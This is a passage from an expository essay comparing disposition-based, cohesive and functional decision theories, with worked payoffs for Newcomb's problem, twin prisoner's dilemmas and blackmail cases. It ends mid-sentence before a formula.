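Fisher presented *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* at workshops and conferences between 2002 and 2005, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), which does not list it among his publications. He thinks Gauthier's formulation has important problems and develops a version he considers easier to defend.

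In Fisher's version, every description of a scenario has a critical point. This is the latest time before the choice that would have been "a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions". The theory then assesses an act in three steps:

1. Find the critical point of the scenario.
2. For each disposition the agent might have had from then on, work out how well things could be expected to go, including how other people would respond to it.
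3. Count the act as rational if it comes from the disposition that does best.

In Newcomb's problem, Fisher places the critical point before the agent's visit to the predictor, because it has to come before the predictor decides what to put in the opaque box. A disposition to one-box can then influence the prediction, so it does far better than a disposition to two-box. If the critical point came after the predictor had filled the box, no disposition could affect its contents, and the theory's recommendation would be the same as CDT's.

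The theory counts only the effects of a disposition, so it avoids EDT's difficulty with the smoking lesion. Becoming someone who abstains does not remove an existing lesion, so smoking is still rational for a person who enjoys it.

### The two cases in Fisher's theory

In the blackmail case, the critical point comes before the blackmailer studies her victim. Barring a mistake, she sends the letter if the victim is disposed to pay but not if the victim is disposed to refuse, so refusing is rational. Refusing remains rational even if a letter comes by mistake, because the theory judges the act by a disposition that was best at the critical point. Gauthier would have agreed in the 1980s, but under his 1994 test the victim should pay.

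This result depends on the blackmailer working quickly. Suppose the blackmailer makes her prediction in January and starts the program that sends the letter in June. The victim's character could develop naturally during the spring, so the latest natural opportunity for shaping the victim's dispositions seems to fall after the prediction. By then, a disposition to refuse cannot prevent the letter and would cost the victim $1,000,000 if it came. The theory would therefore advise paying, and a good predictor would have foreseen this in January. Fisher says that the critical point precedes the first events of the story in scenarios of short duration. In longer scenarios, it is hard to see how the critical point can be both the latest opportunity and early enough to influence the prediction.

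He also places the critical point before the first events in a prisoner's dilemma between psychologically similar players, which suggests that he wants them to cooperate. As with Gauthier, whether the theory supports cooperating depends on how the players came to be alike. It does if someone copies the agent after the critical point. If the two merely happen to think alike, it supports defecting, and an earlier critical point would not change this, because the agent's character never causally affects the other player's.

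### What we use the notion of rationality for

Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give us no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He proposes to choose between them by looking at what people use a notion of rationality for, which he regards as an empirical question. He argues that we should accept his theory because it serves those purposes better than CDT does.

The strength of this argument depends on which uses of the notion of rationality we consider. Parents and teachers call choices sensible or foolish partly to influence later behaviour, which they can do by shaping dispositions. A notion that favours profitable dispositions suits this purpose well. But a victim holding the letter may also ask what it is rational to do. She probably wants to know which act will leave her better off, and CDT is better suited to answering that question. Fisher would need to show that the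 educational use matters more, or that a single notion has to serve both purposes.

Some informal evidence suggests that people think about dispositions when they judge these cases. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes used EDT's reasoning. Many of these one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was there. Schwarz thinks that a rational agent might end up one-boxing because of such a commitment, but could not rationally decide to one-box.

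### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had defended standard decision theory by attributing certain disasters to the agent's inability to bind herself. Meacham argues that she would avoid these disasters without binding herself if she followed a different rule. Under this rule, she does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, had she been able to.

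One of the disasters is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. A policy of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping would be worth almost 1. No such policy is the best, since taking one more piece is always slightly better, but Meacham allows an agent to choose one that is close enough.

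His rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory, evaluates what he calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, her current utilities and the acts open to her. It is therefore a policy, in a form that takes account of everything she has come to believe. Its value is:

```
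CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)
```

*CS* is the proposition that the agent will follow a particular strategy, and *w* is a complete way the world might be. The agent's initial utility for that world is iu(w), and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence, or degree of belief, in it, supposing she follows the strategy. For each strategy, she multiplies these two values for every world and adds up the products. She then finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

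The colon in ic(w : CS) can stand for either evidential or causal supposition. In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is the ordinary probability of *w* given *CS*. The causal version uses imaging, which shifts the probability of each world to the worlds that would have come about if she had followed the strategy. Facts that would not be affected by her following it stay the same.

### Cohesive advice to the victim and the twin

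Let *b* be the victim's initial credence that a blackmailer will one day consider her as a target. The evidential version gives:

```
CoEU(pay if a letter comes)    = b × (−1,000)
CoEU(refuse if a letter comes) = b × 0 = 0
```

Refusing is better for any *b* above zero, even after the letter arrives, because the calculation still uses the credences she had at the beginning. A strategy can assign one act to someone who has received a letter and another to someone who has not, so what she has learned affects which act she performs, but not which strategy is best. Meacham points out that his theory, unlike Gauthier's 1994 theory, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. A victim who had never thought about blackmail until the letter came should therefore refuse.

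The causal version also advises refusing if the blackmailer studies her after the starting point. If she had bound herself at that point to refuse, the blackmailer would have predicted refusal and sent no letter. If she could not have affected the prediction, for example because it was made before she was born, the causal version advises paying.

The evidential and causal versions disagree about twins if the agent and her twin came to be alike without either affecting the other. She observes nothing before choosing, so each version compares her options as ordinary EDT or CDT would, but with her initial credences instead of her current ones. The evidential version therefore advises cooperating, and the causal version advises defecting. Both advise cooperating if someone creates the twin by copying her after the starting point, because binding herself beforehand would have bound the copy too.

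| Case | Fisher | Cohesive, causal | Cohesive, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin copied from the agent after the starting point | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Twin who merely happens to be alike | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Blackmail letter, prediction made after the starting point | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

(For Fisher, the starting point is the critical point.)

Meacham also sketches a "global" version that coordinates different agents. It evaluates plans that assign a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent should then do her part in the best plan. Under the causal version, this would lead twins to cooperate only if they wanted the same things, because each agent ranks the plans by her own utilities. The agent's favorite plan has her defecting while her twin cooperates, which gets her $1,001,000. Her twin's favorite is the reverse, so when each does their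 own part, both defect.

### Fixing the initial credences

If the victim's initial credences already included the fact that the letter had arrived, she would evaluate every strategy on that assumption, and paying would be best. Cohesive decision theory therefore protects her only if those credences leave it uncertain whether the letter will arrive. Meacham considers three ways to choose these initial credences.

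Taken literally, an agent's initial credences are the first degrees of belief she ever had. This reading makes Meacham uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to favour her first credences over, say, her last. He prefers to use something like her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Some philosophers think everyone should have the same ur-priors, while others think they can differ from person to person. A third suggestion, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

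An agent may also be unsure what her initial credences were, and her desires may have changed since. Meacham offers a second formula that depends only on her current state:

```
CoEU2(CS) = Σ cr(ic) × [ Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w) ]
```

Here u(w) is her current utility for a world, and cr(ic) is her current credence that *ic* was her initial credence function. She calculates the strategy's value under each initial credence function she might have had and averages the results.

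In the blackmail case, this average is very sensitive to doubt about what the victim's initial credences included. Suppose she was always certain that a blackmailer would consider her, but thinks there is a chance *e* that her initial credences already included the letter. We can let the blackmailer be very slightly fallible, so that refusing is possible even then. Paying is worth about −1,000 either way, while refusing is worth about −1,000,000 × *e*, so she should refuse only if *e* is below roughly 0.1%. Ur-priors remove the problem because they contain no evidence and so cannot include the letter.

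But ur-priors must still assign a probability to each kind of situation, and these probabilities can determine which strategy is best. Schwarz, who treats the theories of Fisher, Meacham, and Yudkowsky and Soares as one family, shows this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

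Let *n* be the initial credence that the agent will face Newcomb's problem and *m* the initial credence that she will face Newcomb's Revenge. With perfect predictors, the evidential version compares:

```
One-box in Newcomb's problem:   n × 1,000,000 + m × 1,000
Two-box in Newcomb's problem:   n × 1,000     + m × 1,001,000

One-boxing is better if         n > 1.001 × m
```

If *m* is larger than *n*, an agent who is certain that she is in Newcomb's original problem should still take both boxes, and will predictably leave with $1,000. This is because the theory ranks strategies by what she believed before she learned that no demon is taking revenge on her.

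Schwarz thinks we cannot say which disposition is better without more information about the world. A commenter on his post replies that vengeful demons are rare, whereas ordinary life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem, because people give trust and power to those whose character they approve of. This seems true, but ur-priors include no evidence about human life, so anyone who relies on them has to explain why someone who knows nothing should think Newcomb's problem more likely than its opposite.

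Greene instead starts from the agent's present view of her situation, including its probabilities and causal relations. He would imagine a situation in which that view is accurate and compare how well people who follow different decision theories do there on average. So an agent who is sure that she faces Newcomb's problem can ignore Newcomb's Revenge. But Greene leaves open which of her beliefs belong in the description. If they include the blackmail victim's belief that a letter has arrived, and every imagined agent starts with a letter, those who refuse do worst. In his earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013), he is closer to Meacham, recommending the plans that would maximise expected value "at the beginning" instead of the acts that maximise it now.

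### Meacham's verdict

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should choose what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she now knows more. He replies that this complaint is hard to make compelling. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it means following cohesive decision theory, then an agent who follows it is already being reasonable by her current credences. In his view, the theory is justified to the extent that its advice matches our intuitions about cases.

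The reply shows that the complaint begs the question, but it also makes the theory depend on the kind of evidence that Fisher considers indecisive. If someone finds it obvious that the victim should pay once she has the letter, then by Meacham's own standard they have a reason to reject the theory.

Meacham thinks the theory becomes more attractive once we stop excusing standard decision theory for what happens to agents who cannot bind themselves. But he does not claim that the theory is correct, and he allows that some form of standard theory may still be the most plausible. He also acknowledges that the theory has counterintuitive consequences, such as the evidential version's advice to one-box even when both boxes are transparent.

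Another is its advice to an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but thinks she will probably drink if she goes. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to her, going without drinking 5, and going and drinking −100. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would drink, going is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 100 = −79 under standard decision theory, so she should stay at home. But the best strategy is to go and not drink, which is worth 5. Cohesive decision theory evaluates this strategy on the supposition that she follows it throughout, so it recommends going to the bar. A theory of dispositions could avoid this by comparing only dispositions she could really have, which may not include going to bars and staying sober.

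## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a shared procedure

Nothing the agent does or becomes affects a twin who merely happens to think like her, so Fisher's theory and the causal version of Meacham's both advise her to defect. The evidential version of Meacham's theory advises her to cooperate, but it also gives weight to correlations that have nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) considers the effects of her act, but the only correlations it counts are those that arise because two systems depend on the same function.

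### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, even if they differ in design and neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. When two systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it.

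The calculators' agreement does not require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would also agree. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the display of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

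A predictor who models the agent's reasoning is like the second calculator, whereas the lesion in the smoking case is like the colour. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking. To show that the two cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an agent who follows CDT would bind herself to do. She would gladly bind herself to one-box before the prediction, but not to abstain from smoking, because abstaining would not protect her from cancer. The test is limited, because binding herself would have no effect on a twin who merely happens to think like her, yet FDT treats his choice as dependent too.

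### How the theory developed

According to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), FDT developed through largely unpublished discussions among several people. One forerunner was Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) introduced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Drescher argued that an agent can have reason to act for the sake of something her act does not cause.

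In 2009 Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. An agent who follows it uses her initial probabilities to choose her response to each observation, much as Meacham's agent does. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), the agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, everywhere that computation occurs. FDT combines this idea with Dai's treatment of observations.

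Yudkowsky and Soares also list Gauthier's 1994 paper and Meacham's among works with similar ideas. Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a philosophy journal, complained that the paper did not mention Fisher's theory or *Morals by agreement*, which were motivated by the same kinds of cases.

### The formula and the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. The agent has a probability distribution *P* and a graph *G*, whose arrows show which variables depend on which. To evaluate an option, she carries out an intervention, written "do". She sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. She then works out the expected value of *V*, which measures how good the outcome is for her:

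```
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )
FDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

In both lines, *x* is what she has observed. In CDT she intervenes on her physical act, while in FDT she intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. The formulas also treat her observation differently. CDT conditions on it, as the term "Obs = x" shows. In FDT it is an input to the procedure, so it determines which output she is choosing.

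For the twin case, the graphs look like this:

```
CDT:  [her act] ──────────→ her payoff
      his act ────────────→ her payoff

FDT:  [procedure's output] ──→ her act ──→ her payoff
                           └─→ his act ──→ her payoff
```

The brackets mark the point of intervention. In the CDT graph, no arrow leads from her act to his, so his act stays fixed when she imagines changing hers. Levinstein and Soares sum up FDT in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." FDT still recommends an act to her, rather than a new algorithm.

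The FDT formula refers to itself, because the agent's model contains a variable for the output of FDT applied to that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The agent's model can include a variable for the output without the agent knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

Finding the right graph is harder. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. In their examples they draw the arrows themselves from the description of each case.

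### What an observation changes

The transparent Newcomb problem shows what the different treatment of observations does. Suppose the agent sees a million dollars in box B. Under CDT she conditions on this, so both of her options include the million. Under FDT she chooses what her procedure outputs when box B is full, and the predictor's decision to fill the box depends on that output. Let *t* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw B empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

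```
One-box when full:  0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × t × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10t
Two-box when full:  0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × t × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990t
```

One-boxing is better whatever *t* is, so she leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. If her procedure outputs two-boxing, the predictor leaves B empty 99% of the time, so she rarely gets the chance to take both boxes when B is full. For a similar reason, an FDT agent refuses the blackmailer after the letter has arrived.

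Schwarz points out that this rules out a natural way of describing FDT, in terms of what would happen if she performed the act, because she does not perform it in some of the scenarios FDT uses. He recommends describing the supposition as one about what FDT outputs for a given problem. This is clearer and matches the formula.

### The exact twin

In the twin case the agent observes nothing before choosing, so only the point of intervention matters. If she sets the procedure's output to "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, regardless of how the two came to be alike.

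An agent who knows that she follows FDT can foresee that she and her twin will both cooperate, but under FDT this gives her no reason to defect for the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why for Newcomb's problem, and their explanation carries over. To evaluate defecting, she supposes that their shared procedure outputs "defect", and on that supposition her twin defects too. Her confidence that he will in fact cooperate does not enter into the comparison. She need not believe that any signal passes between the rooms or that her choice affects the past.

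### A twin who may not be a twin

Real people are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose the agent thinks that the other player runs the same procedure as she does with probability *q*. If he doesn't, he decides in some unrelated way and cooperates with probability *c*, whatever her procedure outputs. Her options are then worth:

```
Cooperate:  q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × c × 1,000,000
Defect:     q × 1,000     + (1 − q) × (c × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

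Gain from cooperating:  1,000,000 × q − 1,000
```

The probability *c* cancels out, because an unrelated player's choice adds the same amount to both options. FDT recommends cooperating when *q* is above 0.001. The threshold is this low because cooperating gives the other player a thousand times as much as it costs. If it gave him only $2,000, *q* would have to exceed 0.5.

This threshold is equivalent to Lewis's. When the other player shares her procedure with probability *q*, the average chance that his act matches hers is (1 + *q*)/2, which is above Lewis's 0.5005 exactly when *q* is above 0.001. EDT and FDT therefore agree here, provided the shared procedure is the only source of the correlation.

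The agent may also be unsure how much her procedure controls her behaviour. Levinstein and Soares discuss Joyce's Murder Lesion case, in which a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population have a lesion that makes them much more likely to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss.

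A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, so the lesion cannot change what FDT outputs. It has to affect behaviour in some other way. In one version that Levinstein and Soares describe, everyone has a chance *y* of shooting or holding back automatically, whatever FDT outputs, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. FDT controls the act with probability 1 − *y*, and a fifth of the people it controls have the lesion:

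```
Gain from outputting "shoot" = (1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10)
                             = 2 × (1 − y)
```

FDT therefore recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, because many of them shoot automatically and miss. They add that filling in the details differently could change the advice. FDT may therefore require a fuller description of the case than CDT does, including how an outside influence bypasses the agent's reasoning.

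### Why a match rate does not establish *q*

The agent cannot reliably estimate *q* just by observing how often people like her make the same choice, because people's choices can match for other reasons. If 95% of people cooperate, independently of one another, two strangers will match about 90% of the time even though neither choice depends on the other.

One person's choice can be good evidence about another's even if they don't share a decision procedure. Suppose two players went to the same school but don't know what kind of school it was. At half of all schools, 90% of pupils grow up to cooperate, and at the other half 10% do. The schools affect their pupils' temperaments, but each pupil decides independently. Two pupils from the same school make the same choice 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

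In another group of pairs, the second player runs the first player's procedure with probability 0.64 and otherwise tosses a coin. These pairs also match 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. If half of the players in each group cooperate, records of the two groups' choices would look the same. In either group, an agent's partner cooperates 82% of the time if she cooperates and 18% of the time if she defects, so EDT recommends cooperating in both. Under FDT, she needs to know why the choices match, because cooperating gains her $639,000 in the group with shared procedures but loses her $1,000 in the group from the same school.

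Levinstein and Soares make the same point about predictors. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor goes only by eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her procedure. Elsewhere they suggest that a reliable predictor's forecasts depend on the agent's procedure no matter how the predictor makes them. The example shows that this needs qualifying, because the predictor is nearly always right about blue-eyed people but would be wrong about one who took only box B. His forecasts depend on an agent's procedure only if they would still be accurate if the procedure's output changed, and a record of past successes may not show whether they would.

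MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT therefore fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing helped motivate the theory. A defender can accept this where the predictor looks only at eye colour, since two-boxing seems sensible there. But standard descriptions of Newcomb's problem give the predictor's success rate and not her method, so we cannot tell from them what FDT recommends.

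### Supposing that a function has another output

If the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity. Supposing that it outputs "defect" for that input is a counterpossible supposition, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. On the standard account of "if it were so" conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed, every conditional that supposes something impossible is true. FDT needs an account on which some of these conditionals are true and others false, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that no full account exists.

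Schwarz raises three worries about this. One is that mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions and accept whatever follows. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and derive a contradiction. If FDT worked this way, supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million dollars and that it held a round square.

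Another worry is that the agent's probabilities may become incoherent. While she supposes that her procedure outputs "defect", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could not calculate anything. But elementary mathematical facts can entail that the procedure does not output "defect". She would then be certain of some claims without being certain of what follows from them, which breaks the rules of probability. In support of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem applies to it. The theorem derives the maximisation of expected utility from more basic conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts the claim because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent under each supposition.

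His third worry is about what else would change if the agent's procedure defected against a twin. If she can't assume that it would still one-box in Newcomb's problem, defecting might also cost her $979,000 the next time she meets a predictor. FDT would then recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims, such as the twin prime conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent who follows FDT only has to answer questions such as how a prediction would change if her procedure's output were different, not reason about every impossibility. People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

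The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent is still deciding. She doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, just as mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want the theory to work for an agent who is almost certain she will one-box. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that her procedure outputs it, which she is almost certain is impossible. Uncertainty about open conjectures is a poor model for that.

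Their formula gives a better answer to the worry that anything follows from the agent's supposition. She changes one variable and follows the arrows in the graph instead of deriving every logical consequence, so she would infer a contradiction such as a round square only if the graph had an arrow leading to it. The formula also suggests an answer to the worry about other problems. In the calculation for the transparent boxes, *t* is the same in both lines, so her response to an empty box stays fixed while she varies her response to a full one. But this is a choice about how to draw the graph, and they give no general rule for making it. In their preferred version of FDT, the agent chooses a whole policy, so she would consider her responses to a full box and an empty one together.

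### Could a possible supposition do the same work?

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem. That supposition could easily be true, and using it would bring FDT closer to the dispositional theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this meets the same difficulty. A predictor who has studied her actual function will predict the output of that function. For the prediction to match her act, the agent has to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition.

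Their reply is convincing for a twin who just happens to be like the agent, since his character would have been the same whatever hers was. FDT needs the impossible supposition to connect the twins without relying on causes or evidence. The reply is weaker when a predictor studies the agent after her character has formed. If she had been a different kind of person, the predictor would have studied that person, so an ordinary causal supposition is enough to connect her character to the prediction.

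In a correspondence published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the development of FDT, Soares argues that every decision theory has to consider impossibilities. A deterministic agent will take only one of her options, and a complete description of her and the world rules out the others. He thinks the important question is which impossibilities to imagine, and that CDT uses the wrong ones.

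Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with cases based on the legend of a man who has an appointment with Death. In a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has perfectly predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. The man values his life at $1,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin to choose between the cities. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so buying it raises the man's chance of surviving from zero to one half.

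But under CDT he holds fixed his beliefs about where Death will be. Whatever those beliefs are, at least one city seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, which is worth at least $500. Buying the coin is worth $500 minus its price, so he declines it. Levinstein and Soares conclude that he is relying on scenarios in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake. They allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets this case wrong.

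Schwarz also denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. When a causal decision theorist imagines someone taking one box, he says, she also imagines that person's decision function outputting one-boxing. This seems right for ordinary agents, who could have acted differently if their past or their brain had been slightly different. The inconsistency Soares points to appears only when we add a complete description of the agent, whereas FDT's supposition is impossible even without one. Soares's argument shows that we often reason usefully about things that cannot happen, but it does not provide the missing theory.

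### The search for a formal account

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats FDT's counterintuitive advice and its need for a theory of counterpossibles as separate challenges, and concentrates on the theory.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the older theories, EDT and CDT, using nonparametric structural equation models, a standard tool in causal inference. He also proposes a "personal decision theory", which tells an agent to maximise a subjective model of her own counterfactual utility. To compare theories, he considers what would happen if an intervention such as education made a whole population follow one of them. Structural equations can describe precisely how an outcome depends on an act. To use them for FDT, we would also need equations for how predictions and other people's acts depend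 on the output of a function, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to find these.

### Which procedure is an agent running?

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an agent would have to know which other systems depend on the same function as she does. MacAskill objects that there is no real fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It computes a different function if its minus sign means what ours does, but the same function in a different notation if the sign means the opposite. In his view, whether the two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays.

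A defender of FDT can reply that the theory doesn't require the two functions to be identical. Under either interpretation, the foreign display depends on the sum in a regular way. If the sum were different, both displays would be different, and anyone who understood one could work out the other. Similarly, an agent can still use its own reasoning to predict a twin whose "cooperate" and "defect" buttons have swapped labels. This reply seems to answer the example, but not the broader claim that a physical process can be interpreted as running many different algorithms.

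Another reply is that the graph represents the agent's own view of her situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios she imagines to notes on scratch paper, and they take no position on what computations are. Levinstein and Soares add that she can partly infer the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. But these probabilities aren't enough in the school example, where they are the same whether or not the players share a procedure. If nothing else settles which graph is correct, two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs and get opposite recommendations from FDT, without either making a mistake.

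Defenders can also point out that anyone who thinks having a mind consists in running a certain computation needs facts about algorithms too. This will reassure people who already hold that view of the mind, but causal decision theorists can choose between the boxes without relying on it.

A remaining question is how alike two procedures must be to count as the same under FDT. MacAskill argues that FDT makes rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. Each twin in a series could be slightly less like the agent than the one before. If dependence is all or nothing, it must end at some point in the series, and the value of cooperating would suddenly drop there by up to a million dollars.

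Treating similarity as a matter of probability weakens this objection. The agent's estimate of *q* can fall gradually as the twins become less like her, and FDT's advice changes at *q* = 0.001, where cooperating and defecting are worth the same. But this works only if she is unsure whether a given twin shares her procedure. If she knew exactly how each twin thinks, she would have no such uncertainty, and FDT would have to specify what a slightly different procedure would output if hers gave a different answer.

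Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms. In the correspondence that MIRI published, Soares's correspondent suggests treating two agents' choices as random draws from related distributions that may also depend on each agent's private information. Soares agrees that this is general enough if the distributions can come from any computer program that uses randomness.

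He adds that agents who model each other can fall into endless loops, where one reasons about what the other thinks about her reasoning. Researchers at MIRI found a way to give such agents stable beliefs about each other using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what other programs would do. They combined it with CDT instead of FDT, partly because no general method existed for computing what would follow if a function had a different output.

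## Blackmail with numbers: error rates, indifferent blackmailers and the termite letter

A blackmailer who never makes mistakes won't write to someone who would refuse, so a person who follows FDT never actually has to refuse. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, she may get a letter anyway, with a million dollars at stake. Whether refusing is still right under FDT depends on how often he makes them.

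### What the victim compares after the letter arrives

A victim holding the letter is in the same position as an agent who sees a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem. She is choosing what her procedure outputs when a letter has come, and the blackmailer's prediction depends on that output. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a letter would cost her $1,000,000, but the blackmailer predicts refusal and almost certainly leaves her alone. Refusing comes out better because she evaluates it by supposing a world in which the blackmailer probably never sent the letter she is holding.

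This looks like ignoring evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the letter does affect what she does, because without it she would be choosing a different output.

They add that she would not want to switch to CDT temporarily. If her decision procedure switched to CDT whenever a letter came, she would pay, and blackmailers would target her. FDT therefore seems to avoid the reversion problem that MacIntosh raised for Gauthier, whose farmer has reason to change how he deliberates once he has received help. It does so only because the victim assesses switching in the same way as she assesses paying, so this stability will not persuade anyone who thinks she should take the letter's arrival as given.

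### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Let *c* be the sum demanded, *L* the damage if the victim refuses, and *e* the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Suppose that she always recognises people who would pay. The average costs are then:

```
Paying if a letter comes:      c
Refusing if a letter comes:    e × L

Refusing is better if          e < c/L
```

With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, the threshold error rate is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use a rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The victim should therefore refuse, even though she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares also say she should pay if the chance of error is "0.011%", but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, compared with $1,100 at 0.11%.

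FDT requires much higher predictive accuracy to recommend refusing than to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where 99% is easily enough. If a blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 1% of refusers, refusing costs $10,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so FDT recommends paying. This is because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a very good chance of $1,000,000, whereas a refuser risks losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

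When the demand is small, the blackmailer must be even more reliable for FDT to recommend refusing. In Schwarz's version of the case, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1, and he objects that FDT advises against paying. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT gives this advice only when *e* is below one in a million. Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, so his objection stands if she is reliable enough. But if she made one mistake in ten thousand, refusing would cost the victim $100 on average to save $1, and FDT would recommend paying.

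| Demand | Chance of wrongly expecting payment | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| $1,000 | 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| $1,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pay |
| $1 | 0.01% | $1 | $100 | Pay |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000,000 | $1 | $0.50 | Refuse |

The formula is also awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents resist extortion. At an error rate of 0.09%, the victim refuses a demand for $1,000 but would pay $899. At 1%, she would pay almost $10,000. A blackmailer can therefore get more from an FDT agent known to be less accurate, and nothing from one known to make no errors.

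### Blackmailers who ignore predictions

Some blackmailers may not try to predict anything. Let *s* be the share of blackmailers who threaten everyone they consider, and suppose the victim can't tell them apart from the rest. A person who would pay still gets a letter every time. For a person who would refuse, the condition becomes:

```
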